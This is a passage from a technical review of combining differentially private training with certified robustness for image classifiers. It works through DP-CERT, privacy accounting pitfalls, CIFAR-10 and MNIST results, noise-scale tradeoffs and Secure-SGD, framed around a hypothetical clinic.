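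De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) introduced steps 3 and 4 to private training in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, calling them augmentation multiplicity. They aimed to improve ordinary accuracy, and their copies were random crops and mirror images. Replacing each image with one altered copy, as ordinary training does, made their private models worse, probably because it adds variance to gradients that are already noisy. Averaging over 16 copies raised accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images from 71.2% to 78.4% at ε = 8.

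Each extra copy of a record needs its own gradient, which adds computation. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) describes open-source code that handles multiple copies per record and spreads large batches over many devices.

### Why the copies and the smoothing cost no extra privacy

If two datasets are identical except that one contains an extra patient, and a single training step starts from the same parameters on both, the distributions of the two updates can differ only if the batch includes that patient.

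If we fix the random noise that goes into everyone's copies, every other record contributes the same clipped average to both sums, because its gradients depend only on its own image, the fixed noise and the current parameters. The extra patient contributes one vector, the clipped average of K + 1 gradients. That vector has length at most C, however unusual the scan is and however many copies there are.

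The two sums therefore differ by at most C, as in ordinary DP-SGD, and gradient noise of ρC hides the difference equally well. This holds for every draw of the noise on the copies, so it also holds when that noise is random. The analysis of sampling and composition is unchanged, so ε is the same for any K. Under replace-one adjacency the sums can differ by 2C, as they can in DP-SGD.

The argument requires each average to depend on only one record. Batch normalization violates this requirement because it rescales each image's features using statistics from the whole batch. De and colleagues replaced it with group normalization, which works within a single image. Mixup also violates the requirement because it blends two or more training images into one. *DP-Mix* (2023) points out that averaging before clipping can't be applied directly to mixup.

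Smoothing adds no privacy loss, whatever σ the clinic uses, because it is post-processing that does not access the training records again. But if the clinic tries several values of σ on its training patients' scans and keeps the best, that choice uses the data again, and the computed ε does not cover it.

### Clipping each copy separately

Suppose a programmer treats every copy as a separate record, clipping each copy's gradient to length C before adding it to the batch sum. One patient then contributes K + 1 vectors of length up to C. These may all point the same way, so the sensitivity rises to (K + 1)C while the noise stays at ρC, and the effective noise multiplier falls to ρ/(K + 1). With ρ = 4 and 15 copies plus the original, the multiplier is 0.25.

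Even one extra copy of each record weakens the privacy guarantee substantially, because it doubles the sensitivity. If a training run behaves like a single Gaussian mechanism with ε = 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, then μ ≈ 0.72. Doubling the sensitivity raises μ to 1.44, which corresponds to ε ≈ 6.7 at the same δ. The exact figure would differ with randomly sampled batches.

This mistake is easy to make without noticing. It happens when the software treats each row of a batch as a record and the copies are stacked into the batch. The reported ε will still be 3, because the privacy accountant receives only q, ρ and T. Making the copies before training and saving them as extra files has a similar effect, as *DP-Mix* warns. DP-SGD then protects each file separately, so a patient with several files gets only the weaker guarantee of group privacy.

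The problem is that the copies' contributions add up. Clipping each copy's gradient to C and then averaging would be safe, since an average of vectors no longer than C is also no longer than C. Averaging before clipping probably makes better use of the allowed length, because random differences between the copies partly cancel.

De and colleagues tested their own implementation with membership inference attacks and found no more leakage than the theory permits. Such a test can expose a gross error like this one, but passing it does not prove the accounting is right.

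### No privacy credit for noise on the images

Noise on the training images also obscures them a little. Wu and colleagues say this may strengthen privacy, but they don't count it in their privacy accounting.

One reason is that counting noise on an image as a privacy mechanism requires a limit on how far apart two images can be, called the sensitivity. A useful limit would mean shrinking the images, which hurts accuracy. As a rough calculation, a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If each value lies between 0 and 1, two images can be as much as √3,072 ≈ 55 apart. With σ = 0.25, a single noisy copy then has μ ≈ 222, and Dong and colleagues already describe μ = 3 as basically not private.

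The other reason is that DP-CERT also trains on the clean original image. Noise on a copy can't hide an image that also enters the gradient without noise. Wu and colleagues keep the original because they found doing so improves results.

Tang (2021), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness*, takes the opposite view and counts part of the input noise towards the training budget. A later section covers whether that works.

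### Four ways to train

DP-CERT has four variants, which differ in how they alter the images and what they add to the training objective. DP-Gaussian is the procedure above with nothing added.

DP-SmoothAdv uses adversarial examples instead of Gaussian copies. For each record, it searches within a set distance of the original for the image that most increases the smoothed classifier's error. It changes the image in small steps and estimates the best direction for each step from several noisy versions. This makes training considerably slower.

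DP-Stability uses copies with Gaussian noise added, and it adds a penalty when the network's class probabilities for a noisy copy differ from those for the original. The penalty is a constant γ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

DP-MACER also uses Gaussian copies, but its penalty targets the certified radius. Let p_y be the average probability that the network gives the true class over the noisy copies, and p_o the highest average for any other class. For images that the smoothed classifier gets right, the added term is

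max{0, γ − (Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_o))}.

The difference between the two Φ⁻¹ terms, multiplied by σ/2, has the same form as Cohen and colleagues' radius, so the penalty pushes the network towards larger radii until the difference reaches γ.

All four variants have the same ε for the same q, ρ and T, because each penalty involves only the versions of one record and is applied before clipping.

### Results on CIFAR-10

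For CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues started from CrossViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it for 10 passes over the data with one noisy copy per record. The private models have a privacy budget of ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which covers only the CIFAR-10 images because they treat ImageNet as public.

The certification used 10,000 noisy copies of each test image and a 99.9% confidence level. The table gives the results for σ = 0.25. At this σ, certifying a radius of 0.25 requires the network to assign more than 84% of the noisy copies to the correct class, after allowing for estimation error.

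| Training method | Accuracy without smoothing | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-private, no noisy copies | 94.79% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 89.74% | 3.3% |
| DP-SGD with adaptive clipping | 89.81% | 2.8% |
| DP-Gaussian | 87.61% | 41.8% |
| DP-SmoothAdv | 87.89% | 44.3% |
| DP-Stability | 88.53% | 41.6% |
| DP-MACER | 87.52% | 41.7% |

DP-SGD alone gives a model that classifies about 90% of clean images correctly but has almost no certified robustness. Its certified accuracy is below the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every image the same label, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size. The non-private model does hardly better than DP-SGD, so the main problem is the lack of noisy training images rather than the privacy noise. Adaptive clipping, which rescales gradients to aid convergence in private training, doesn't help either. Adding a copy of each training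 image with Gaussian noise raises certified accuracy from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowers clean accuracy by about two points.

The experiment does not show how much private training lowers certified accuracy, because Wu and colleagues did not train a non-private network on noisy copies. As a rough reference point, the four non-private classifiers in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) had certified accuracies of 70.6% to 79.3% at the same σ and radius. But those classifiers are different networks, and each relies on a diffusion model to remove the noise first, so privacy accounts for an unknown part of the gap.

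A better starting network may close some of the gap. De and colleagues privately fine-tuned a Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and reached 95.4% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. That is well above the private models in the table, with a smaller privacy budget, but they did not measure certified accuracy.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the four variants perform about equally well, and they recommend the cheaper ones:

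- When training from scratch, use DP-Gaussian, the simplest and fastest.
- When fine-tuning a pretrained network, use DP-Stability, which kept the highest ordinary accuracy.
- Do not use DP-SmoothAdv, because the adversarial search takes too long for what it adds.
- Use as few noisy copies as possible.

DP-SmoothAdv leads by 2.5 points in the table, which seems to contradict the advice on it, but that lead disappears at larger σ, as the next section describes. The preference for DP-Stability is mild because it is based on an advantage of about one point in ordinary accuracy, and the table doesn't show how much results vary over repeated runs.

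The advice on the number of copies comes from experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Using more than two copies barely improved certified accuracy, and replacing each original with a single noisy version worked about as well. De and colleagues used crops and mirror images, which serve a different purpose, and saw ordinary accuracy keep rising up to 32 copies. A clinic that wants to improve both kinds of accuracy may therefore need more copies than Wu and colleagues suggest.

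None of these experiments used medical images. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a 2025 review, found that medical researchers rarely alter training images when they use DP-SGD, because they worry that it makes the gradients more variable, especially when the dataset is small and some diagnoses are rare. The review found no systematic tests of which alterations are compatible with private training, but it did find consistent benefits from pretraining. In one study it covers, private models trained from scratch failed to learn meaningful features, while pretrained ones remained accurate. The clinic would therefore probably fine-tune a pretrained model, and Wu and colleagues recommend DP-Stability for fine-tuning.

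### The comparison with earlier methods

Wu and colleagues also report a large improvement over Secure-SGD, StoBatch and Tang's TransDenoiser, three earlier methods that offer both guarantees (described in later sections). This evidence is much weaker than the comparison with DP-SGD, where everything ran in the same code on the same pretrained network.

They copied the figures for the earlier methods from a 2022 preprint by Tang and colleagues, because the available code was complex and incompatible with theirs. The preprint gave few experimental settings to match. The results for Secure-SGD and StoBatch therefore come from the developers of a competing method. In the 2021 dissertation, Tang mentions correcting an error in the Secure-SGD code, which had used a variance instead of a standard deviation.

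The pretrained networks differ too. TransDenoiser puts a trainable denoiser in front of a fixed classifier built on VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014. Wu and colleagues stress that their CrossViT-Tiny is much smaller, but it is also a more recent design. Size alone isn't enough to tell which network is the better starting point. Tang's classifier was 86% accurate on CIFAR-10 images before any noise was added, which is lower than every private model in the table above.

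The privacy guarantees also cover different things. TransDenoiser's budget applies to the denoiser, with the classifier behind it treated as public, while DP-CERT's applies to the whole fine-tuned network. The budgets may also differ in size. Tang's dissertation gives ε = 1 for its comparison of certified accuracy, while Wu and colleagues report ε = 3 for all the private models in their experiments. The preprint may have used a different budget from the dissertation, but if it also used ε = 1, DP-CERT had the easier task.

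The size of the improvement is unclear. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues report "up to a 2.5× increase" in certified accuracy, but in the body they describe the best variant as "over 250% better" than TransDenoiser at radius 0.7. If TransDenoiser certified 4% of images, 2.5 times as many would be 10%, but 250% more would be 14%.

Either ratio could look impressive even if it reflects few images. Tang's comparison uses σ = 0.25, and the largest certifiable radius at that σ with 10,000 noisy copies is about 0.80. A radius of 0.7 is close to this limit, so it requires more than 99.7% of the votes. If Wu and colleagues kept the same σ, few images would qualify under any method, and a small absolute difference would produce a large percentage. A fair test would give each method the same pretrained network and budget, and report certified accuracy itself at each radius.

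The closest later work, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), addresses a different threat, in which an attacker tampers with training records and then alters the test image to trigger the planted behaviour. Like DP-CERT, it combines DP-SGD with Gaussian noise at inference, but it derives a single certificate from both. DP-CERT's two guarantees remain separate, and its certified radius treats the trained network as fixed, regardless of what was in the training data.

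## How the two noise scales affect accuracy and certified radius

The clinic sets the gradient noise multiplier ρ to protect its patients' privacy and the smoothing noise σ to make its predictions robust. Changing one doesn't alter the formula for the other's guarantee, but both affect p_A, the winning class's share of the votes, and therefore the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A larger σ can lower p_A by making the noisy copies of an input harder to classify, and a larger ρ can lower it because it tends to leave the network less well trained.

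A prediction loses a larger fraction of its radius when the vote is close. Suppose extra gradient noise lowers the winner's share by five percentage points. A drop from 90% to 85% shrinks the radius by 19%, while a drop from 60% to 55% halves it. Close votes are more common at large σ, so a poorly trained network probably loses the largest fraction of its radius there.

### Three values of σ at ε = 3

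Wu and colleagues trained DP-CERT at ε = 3 with σ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. These are the results for DP-Gaussian, the simplest variant.

| Dataset | σ | Accuracy without smoothing | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 98.13% | 95.7% | 0.735 |
| | 0.5 | 97.74% | 94.7% | 1.246 |
| | 1.0 | 96.33% | 85.6% | 1.262 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 84.76% | 75.8% | 0.545 |
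| | 0.5 | 82.42% | 73.0% | 0.879 |
| | 1.0 | 80.96% | 65.4% | 1.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 87.61% | 41.8% | 0.246 |
| | 0.5 | 87.48% | 35.5% | 0.288 |
| | 1.0 | 88.55% | 25.4% | 0.299 |

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 falls from 41.8% to 25.4% as σ increases. A larger σ lowers the share of votes needed to certify this radius, from 84% at σ = 0.25 to 69% at σ = 0.5 and 60% at σ = 1, but the extra noise spreads the votes across classes faster than it lowers the required share.

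The average certified radius rises over the same range. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a network that certifies fewer images at radius 0.25 can have a higher average only if it certifies more at other radii. With 10,000 noisy copies, the largest possible certified radius is 0.80 at σ = 0.25 and 3.2 at σ = 1.

Dividing the average certified radius by σ gives the average of Φ⁻¹(p_A), with wrong predictions counted as zero, which shows how the votes themselves change. On CIFAR-10, this average falls from 0.98 to 0.58 to 0.30 as σ doubles twice. Each doubling nearly halves it, so the radius barely grows. On MNIST, it falls from 2.94 to 2.49 to 1.26. The first doubling lowers it only slightly, so the average radius grows by 70%, but the second nearly halves it, so the radius grows by only 1%.

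At large σ, the average certified radius means little without the certified accuracy beside it. On CIFAR-10, DP-Gaussian's average certified radius rises from 0.288 to 0.299 at σ = 1, but a constant classifier would reach 0.32 by certifying 10% of the test set at the limit of 3.2. The small rise is therefore not a good reason to choose σ = 1. At σ = 0.25, the constant classifier would reach only 0.08, compared with 0.246 for DP-Gaussian.

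The best σ depends on the radius the clinic wants. For a radius of 0.25, the smallest σ did best on all three datasets. A radius of 1 can't be certified with that σ, but it can with 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.5 or 84% at σ = 1. The best σ also differs between images. Using one non-private classifier, Sun and colleagues found the σ that gave each CIFAR-10 test image its largest radius, and these values varied widely.

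Accuracy without smoothing is a poor guide to choosing σ. On CIFAR-10 it varies by only about one percentage point across the three values of σ, because it measures the network on clean images, without the vote over noisy copies. A clinic that reported only this figure would miss most of the accuracy lost when smoothing is applied.

A larger σ increases the certified radius only if the network has been trained to handle the noise. For DP-SGD without noisy copies, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 on MNIST cut certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 88.3% to 10.4% and the average certified radius from 0.606 to 0.260.

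DP-SmoothAdv, the variant that trains on adversarial examples, also gets worse on both measures as σ grows. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is 44.3%, 31.9% and 21.0% at the three values of σ, and its average certified radius falls from 0.275 to 0.237. It does better than DP-Gaussian at σ = 0.25 but worse at both larger values, so its extra training time gives an advantage only at small radii, if at all.

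### The ceiling that sampling sets

The number of noisy copies limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. Suppose all n copies agree and the clinic accepts an error probability of α. If the class's true share were below α^(1/n), a unanimous vote would have had a probability below α. The clinic can therefore claim a share of α^(1/n) and no more, and the largest radius it can certify is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

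For α = 0.001, the usual choice, the formula gives these ceilings.

| Noisy copies per image | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

Wu and colleagues used 10,000 copies, which limits the largest radius they can certify at each σ. Their MNIST results are at or near that maximum. At σ = 0.25, the average certified radius is 0.735, or 92% of the maximum. At σ = 0.5, the most common radius for DP-Gaussian is about 1.6, which is the maximum. More copies would raise these radii without any change to the network. On CIFAR-10, the average at σ = 0.25 is only 31% of the maximum, so split votes limit the radius and extra copies would add little.

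*Robust Privacy* (2026) recommends choosing σ first, based on the size of the region that needs protection, and then using as many noisy copies of the input as the computing budget allows. Extra copies can improve both the accuracy of the vote and the certified radius, and they require only more computation. The paper uses smoothing for a different purpose, to keep an outsider from working out the exact input behind a prediction, but the calculation is the same.

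Using more copies increases the largest certifiable radius only slowly, though. Ten times as many copies add between 0.5σ and 0.7σ to it, while doubling σ doubles it. With 100,000 copies, a clinic that wants to certify a radius of 1 needs σ of at least 0.26, and in practice considerably more, because the network will rarely classify every copy of a scan the same way.

### Whether private training makes a network easier to attack

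All the DP-CERT models have the same ε, so the sweep can't show how gradient noise affects robustness. Most of the evidence on that comes from researchers who attacked networks trained with and without DP-SGD. Such attacks are a less strict test of robustness than a certificate.

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that DP-SGD made a small convolutional network less robust to attack. They trained the same network on MNIST with and without DP-SGD, using ρ = 1.3, a clipping bound of 1 and a privacy budget below ε = 5. On clean images, the private network was 2.6 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Under a 40-step attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.1 of the intensity range, it was 19.5 points less accurate (60.9% against 80.4%). Its decision boundary was also about 15% closer to the images on average.

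The private network was also less accurate on images corrupted by something other than an attack. On a version of MNIST with 31 kinds of corruption, the ordinary network averaged 90.7% accuracy and the private one 74.7%. On images with simulated fog, the ordinary network reached 91.6% and the private one 27.0%. A clinic that receives scans from other hospitals' machines might worry about this kind of change at least as much as about attackers.

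But when Tursynbek and colleagues raised the clipping bound to 3 and beyond, the private network seemed to resist strong single-step attacks better. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, explained this as gradient masking. Many attacks follow the network's gradient to find a harmful change, and they fail if the gradient is zero or extremely large, even when harmful changes are close by. On one network with ρ = 2 and a clipping bound of 10, a gradient-based attack leveled off below 100% success, but an attack that uses only the predicted label succeeded on 98.3% of images with changes of 2-norm 1, compared with 19.1% for the network without privacy.

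Boenisch and colleagues tested two architectures on MNIST. The table shows how much a strong optimization-based attack had to change the images, measured in the 2-norm, to fool the network on every image it tried. Larger values mean a more robust network.

| Training | LeNet | Custom network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| Clipping at 1, no noise | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| ρ = 1.3, clipping at 1 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
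| ρ = 3, clipping at 1 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| ρ = 1.3, clipping at 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| ρ = 3, clipping at 10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Every private setting did worse than ordinary training on LeNet, but on the custom network the settings with a clipping bound of 1 did slightly better. The clipping bound has no effect on ε, so the two networks with ρ = 1.3 and bounds of 1 and 10 are equally private. On the custom architecture, however, one requires a change three times as large as the other. At a fixed learning rate, raising the bound tenfold adds ten times as much noise to each step.

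Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argued that earlier researchers had found private training harmful to robustness because they chose the wrong clipping bounds and learning rates. They took image features from a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a final linear layer on CIFAR-10. They compared settings that earlier work had tuned for accuracy with settings they had tuned for robustness, using an attack that could shift each pixel by up to 4/255 of the intensity range.

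| Budget | Tuned for accuracy: clean | Tuned for accuracy: attacked | Tuned for robustness: clean | Tuned for robustness: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 92.87% | 0.16% | 89.69% | 68.85% |
| ε = 4 | 93.41% | 9.69% | 90.91% | 70.21% |
| ε = 8 | 93.64% | 28.09% | 91.22% | 71.08% |
| No privacy | 94.55% | 15.99% | 94.29% | 53.56% |

At ε = 2, the choice of settings changes accuracy under attack by almost 69 points and clean accuracy by about three. With settings tuned for robustness, lowering ε from 8 to 2 reduces accuracy under attack by only about two points. A clinic that tunes its private network for clean accuracy alone could end up with the model that has 0.16% accuracy under attack and not notice the problem.

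The private models' lead over the non-private one is less convincing. Bu and Zhang searched for robust settings against a weaker attack of 2/255, where the two were almost level at 81.05% and 79.79%. A non-private model tuned for the stronger attack might have closed the gap. The result also comes from training only a linear layer on top of public features. When they trained whole networks on CelebA, a set of face photographs, without a careful search for robust settings, a ResNet18 scored 1.26% under the weaker attack at ε = 2 and 1.19% without privacy. Private training did not reduce robustness there, but the non-private network had almost none.

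Privacy also makes it harder to train for robustness deliberately. Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, trained MNIST networks with and without adversarial examples, both privately (ε = 3.8) and non-privately. Privacy lowered clean accuracy from 99.03% to 96.10% for the ordinary network, and from 99.20% to 94.43% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also improved robustness less under privacy, and the shortfall was larger on CIFAR-10. In their analysis of a linear classifier, gradient noise adds a term to the bound on training error that grows with the number of input dimensions. This may explain the larger shortfall, since CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values as MNIST images.

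*Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proves that learning with both privacy and robustness can take more training examples than learning with either alone, for classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. The proof assumes that images have length at most 1 and that some boundary separates the classes while staying at least a distance γ from every image. Learning a boundary that is robust at nearly that distance takes on the order of 1/γ² examples, and so does learning privately without robustness, up to logarithmic factors. Doing both with an (ε, δ) guarantee takes on the order of √d/γ examples, where d is the number of input values. For d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, and γ = 0.1, these are about 100 and 550 examples if we ignore the constants.

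The proof requires the learner to output a flat boundary, so it doesn't establish the result for neural networks. In their MNIST experiments, Ghazi and colleagues found that private linear classifiers with an exact robustness guarantee overtook networks trained with DP-SGD as the allowed change to the input grew. The comparison favored the networks because they were tested against only one attack.

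Of the comparisons here, only Wu and colleagues' uses randomized smoothing, and its results are mixed. For networks trained without noisy copies, certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25 was as follows.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% |

Both CIFAR-10 figures are below chance, so they provide little evidence about privacy. On the other two datasets, the pattern persists at σ = 0.5, where DP-SGD leads by 18 points on MNIST and trails by 5 on Fashion-MNIST. Together with the attack results, this makes it unlikely that DP-SGD always harms robustness. It often does at the settings people use, and the clipping bound and learning rate can affect robustness more than ε does.

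### Why some images end up exposed

Wu and colleagues looked for an explanation in individual test images. For each image, they measured the input gradient norm, which is how steeply the network's error changes as the pixels change. On MNIST, the distribution of these norms had one peak after ordinary training and two after DP-SGD. One of the two was well below the ordinary network's peak, and the other consisted of images with very large norms. An attacker can raise the error on those images a lot with a small change to the pixels.

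They attribute the second peak to clipping. In ordinary training, a rare or awkward image produces a large gradient, which pulls the network towards classifying it correctly. Clipping shortens that gradient but not the small gradients of easy images, so the easy images gain influence. The network may never learn the rare ones, leaving its error highly sensitive to small changes in them. Adaptive clipping, which gives hard images more weight, brought the distribution closer to the one from ordinary training. DP-Gaussian moved the distribution towards lower values.

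Two peaks could also explain why DP-SGD raises certified accuracy on one dataset and lowers it on another. If most images are in the lower peak, the private network is smoother than the ordinary one for a typical image, and certified accuracy can rise, but it can fall if many images are rare or hard. Wu and colleagues did not test this directly.

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) reached a similar conclusion about rare examples through theoretical analysis. They derived an upper limit on a small convolutional network's error for each group of images. The part of this limit due to gradient noise is larger for groups that make up less of the training data or have fainter distinguishing features. For images under attack, the limit has another term, which grows with the gradient noise and with the square root of the number of training steps. This term arises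 because noise makes the weights larger, which amplifies any change to the input.

A higher upper limit on error doesn't prove that the error itself is higher, and the experiments only partly support that conclusion. On artificial data, Xu and Chen found that robustness fell for some groups as the noise increased. On real images at ε = 3, their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 58% to 3% under attack, but they report no results from a non-private network for comparison.

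Clipping alone does not necessarily reduce robustness. Bu and Zhang analysed a linear classifier for two classes, one more spread out than the other. In ordinary training, the more spread-out class has more influence on the decision boundary because its gradients are larger. Clipping evens out this influence, and the boundary can then settle where it is most robust to attacks of a particular size. In experiments by Boenisch and colleagues, clipping gradients without adding noise made their custom network more robust but LeNet slightly less robust.

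The measure most closely tied to certified radius was the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio a search finds near an image between the change in the network's last-layer features and the change in the image. Wu and colleagues found that, within each training method, images with smaller constants tended to have larger certified radii. They also found that DP-CERT left fewer images with large constants than DP-SGD did. This fits the idea that training on noisy copies of images works by making the network less sensitive to small changes in each image.

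However, the constant doesn't predict which training method will give larger certified radii. DP-Stability had clearly lower constants than the other variants and did best against a simple attack, but at σ = 0.5 on MNIST its average certified radius was almost the same as DP-Gaussian's (1.248 and 1.246). A clinic could use the constant to find scans that are likely to get small radii, but to choose between candidate models it would still have to certify each one.

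### No grid of ε against σ

No published experiment appears to train networks at several values of ε, smooth each at several values of σ, and report certified accuracy for every pair. Wu and colleagues varied σ at a single ε. Bu and Zhang varied ε without smoothing, and Ghazi and colleagues varied ε for linear classifiers, which need no smoothing noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines both noise scales, but uses them to certify robustness against backdoor attacks. Later sections report how the accuracy of Secure-SGD and StoBatch changes with ε.

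Hayes and colleagues trained 2,500 linear classifiers on MNIST, varying the privacy budget ε and the size of the adversarial changes used in training. Accuracy on held-out images tended to fall as ε decreased and as the changes grew. The experiment did not use smoothing or compute certified radii.

It is therefore unknown whether a tighter privacy budget changes the best σ. It might make a smaller σ better, because when votes are close, a lost vote reduces the radius proportionally more at large σ. To find out, the clinic would need a separate training run for each pair of values, since DP-CERT trains on noise of the same σ that it uses at inference. Every run on the patients' records would add to the total ε.

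## Adding noise to a hidden layer during private training

DP-CERT adds its robustness noise to the pixels. An earlier method, Secure-SGD, adds it to the network's first hidden layer and gives some features in that layer more noise than others. Phan, Vu and colleagues (2019) present Secure-SGD in *Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism* as the first method to combine private training with provable robustness in deep learning. DP-SGD protects the training records, and the hidden-layer noise provides the robustness certificate. The two noise sources are less separate than in DP-CERT because Phan and colleagues use the private records to decide how to spread the hidden-layer noise, and their privacy accounting leaves this out.

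### The procedure

1. Give each feature in the first hidden layer a noise weight, which is larger if an attacker could do more harm by changing that feature.
2. Draw a random batch of training records, as in DP-SGD.
3. Pass each record through the network, adding Gaussian noise to the first hidden layer according to the noise weights.
4. Compute each record's gradient, clip it, add equal noise to every coordinate of the sum and update the parameters.
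5. After training, run each new image through the network many times with fresh hidden-layer noise, average the class scores and apply PixelDP's test.

Wu and colleagues describe the uneven noise as noise on the gradient, but the algorithm adds it to the hidden layer. If the clinic fixed the noise weights without looking at its patients' scans, the privacy argument for DP-CERT would apply here too, and ε would be the same as for ordinary DP-SGD.

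Anyone who implements the printed algorithm should change two details. The algorithm draws the hidden-layer noise once, before training starts, so every image would get the same constant offset and the network could learn to cancel it. The certificate would still hold, because it depends only on the noise at inference, but the network would not have been trained with varying noise. The algorithm also does not keep the first layer's sensitivity fixed, as PixelDP's rescaling does. The clinic should therefore compute the sensitivity from the final parameters, which uses no additional privacy budget if the parameters are themselves private.

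### Uneven noise and its sensitivity

Phan and colleagues spread the noise across the features with a rule they call the heterogeneous Gaussian mechanism. Suppose the hidden layer has K features, and let h_k(x) be the value of feature k for image x. The noise weights w₁, …, w_K are positive and add up to 1. The mechanism adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_r√(Kw_k) to h_k(x), so equal weights give every feature noise with the same standard deviation, σ_r.

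The noise scale for changes of size L is

σ_r = Δ_w · L · (√a + √(a + ε_r)) / (√2 · ε_r), where a = ln(√(2/π)/δ_r).

This gives an (ε_r, δ_r) guarantee for every ε_r above 0, provided δ_r is below about 0.48. PixelDP's formula stops at ε_r = 1. The sensitivity Δ_w also depends on the noise weights. It is the largest value of

√( Σ_k (h_k(x) − h_k(x′))² / (Kw_k) )

for two images x and x′ that are one unit apart. A change in a feature with little noise is easier to detect, so it counts for more.

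The proof divides each feature by √(Kw_k), which turns the uneven noise into equal noise and Δ_w into an ordinary sensitivity. The same step works with any formula for Gaussian noise. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calibration (the analytic Gaussian mechanism) needs less noise, but they prefer their own formula because it lets them redistribute the noise. The clinic could redistribute the noise and also add less of it by using the exact calibration with Δ_w. The table gives the noise each formula requires at δ_r = 0.05, as a multiple of Δ_w · L.

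| ε_r | PixelDP's formula | Heterogeneous Gaussian mechanism | Exact calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.54 | 2.55 | 1.33 |
| 4 | not valid | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 8 | not valid | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Uneven weights can increase the total noise. Suppose an attack can change two features by 1 each at once. With equal weights, Δ_w is 1.41. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Δ_w rises to 1.77, and the first feature gets 58% more noise than with equal weights while the second gets 21% less. The total variance is smallest when each weight is proportional to how far the attack can move that feature.

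Phan and colleagues choose the weights differently. They take a pre-trained network and measure how steeply its error changes with each hidden feature, averaged over the training set D:

s_k = average over x in D of |∂loss(x)/∂h_k|^β, and w_k = s_k / (s₁ + … + s_K).

The exponent β, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the noise concentrates on the steepest features. The idea is that these features should get the most noise because an attacker gains most by changing them.

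For attacks that may change every pixel, they replace Δ_w with an upper bound that is easier to compute. Let m_k be the sum of the absolute values of the parameters leading into feature k. The bound is √K times the largest value of m_k/(Kw_k). It holds because the weights add up to 1. However, a single feature with a very small weight can make the bound large, which increases the noise on every feature.

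Phan and colleagues' treatment of convolutional layers is more doubtful. Such a layer produces several feature maps, each by applying one filter across the whole image. They use the largest sensitivity of any single map, reasoning that the network computes each map independently. But all the maps read the same pixels, and later layers combine them, so one attack can shift every map at once. With M maps, the joint sensitivity can be up to √M times the largest single-map sensitivity. The first layer has 32 maps in their MNIST network and 128 in their CIFAR-10 network, so the certified sizes could be too large by factors of up to 5.7 and 11.3, respectively.

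### What a robustness budget of 8 means

Some of the CIFAR-10 experiments use ε_r = 8. Taken literally, PixelDP's test would then require

s_A > e¹⁶ · s_B + (1 + e⁸) · δ_r,

where s_A and s_B are the average scores of the leading class and the runner-up. Since s_A can't exceed 1, the runner-up would have to score below e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. No practical amount of sampling can establish that. With ten classes, 95% confidence and PixelDP's margin of error, it would take about 240 trillion noisy copies of one image, even if the runner-up scored zero on all of them. The δ_r term is also a problem. At PixelDP's usual δ_r = 0.05 it comes to 149, so no prediction could pass.

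The designer puts the value 8 into the noise formula as the budget before training. The largest change that PixelDP's test certifies at prediction time corresponds to a much smaller ε_r.

If the clinic builds its network with ε_r = 8 and δ_r = 0.05 for changes of size L, the noise is σ_r = 0.437 · Δ_w · L. For a scan with average scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and ignoring estimation error, the test passes for ε_r up to 0.98. At that budget, the formula requires noise of 2.59 · Δ_w for each unit of certified size, so the certified size is 0.437L/2.59 = 0.17L. Even with perfect scores, the test would pass only up to ε_r = 2.94, which gives a certified size of 0.45L, so the network can't certify any prediction at the size L it was nominally built for.

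A network built with ε_r = 1 for changes of size 0.17L would have the same noise and certificates. A large ε_r in Secure-SGD therefore means only that the designer used little noise for the stated L. To compare two networks, the clinic needs to know how much noise each one uses and what size of change each is certified against.

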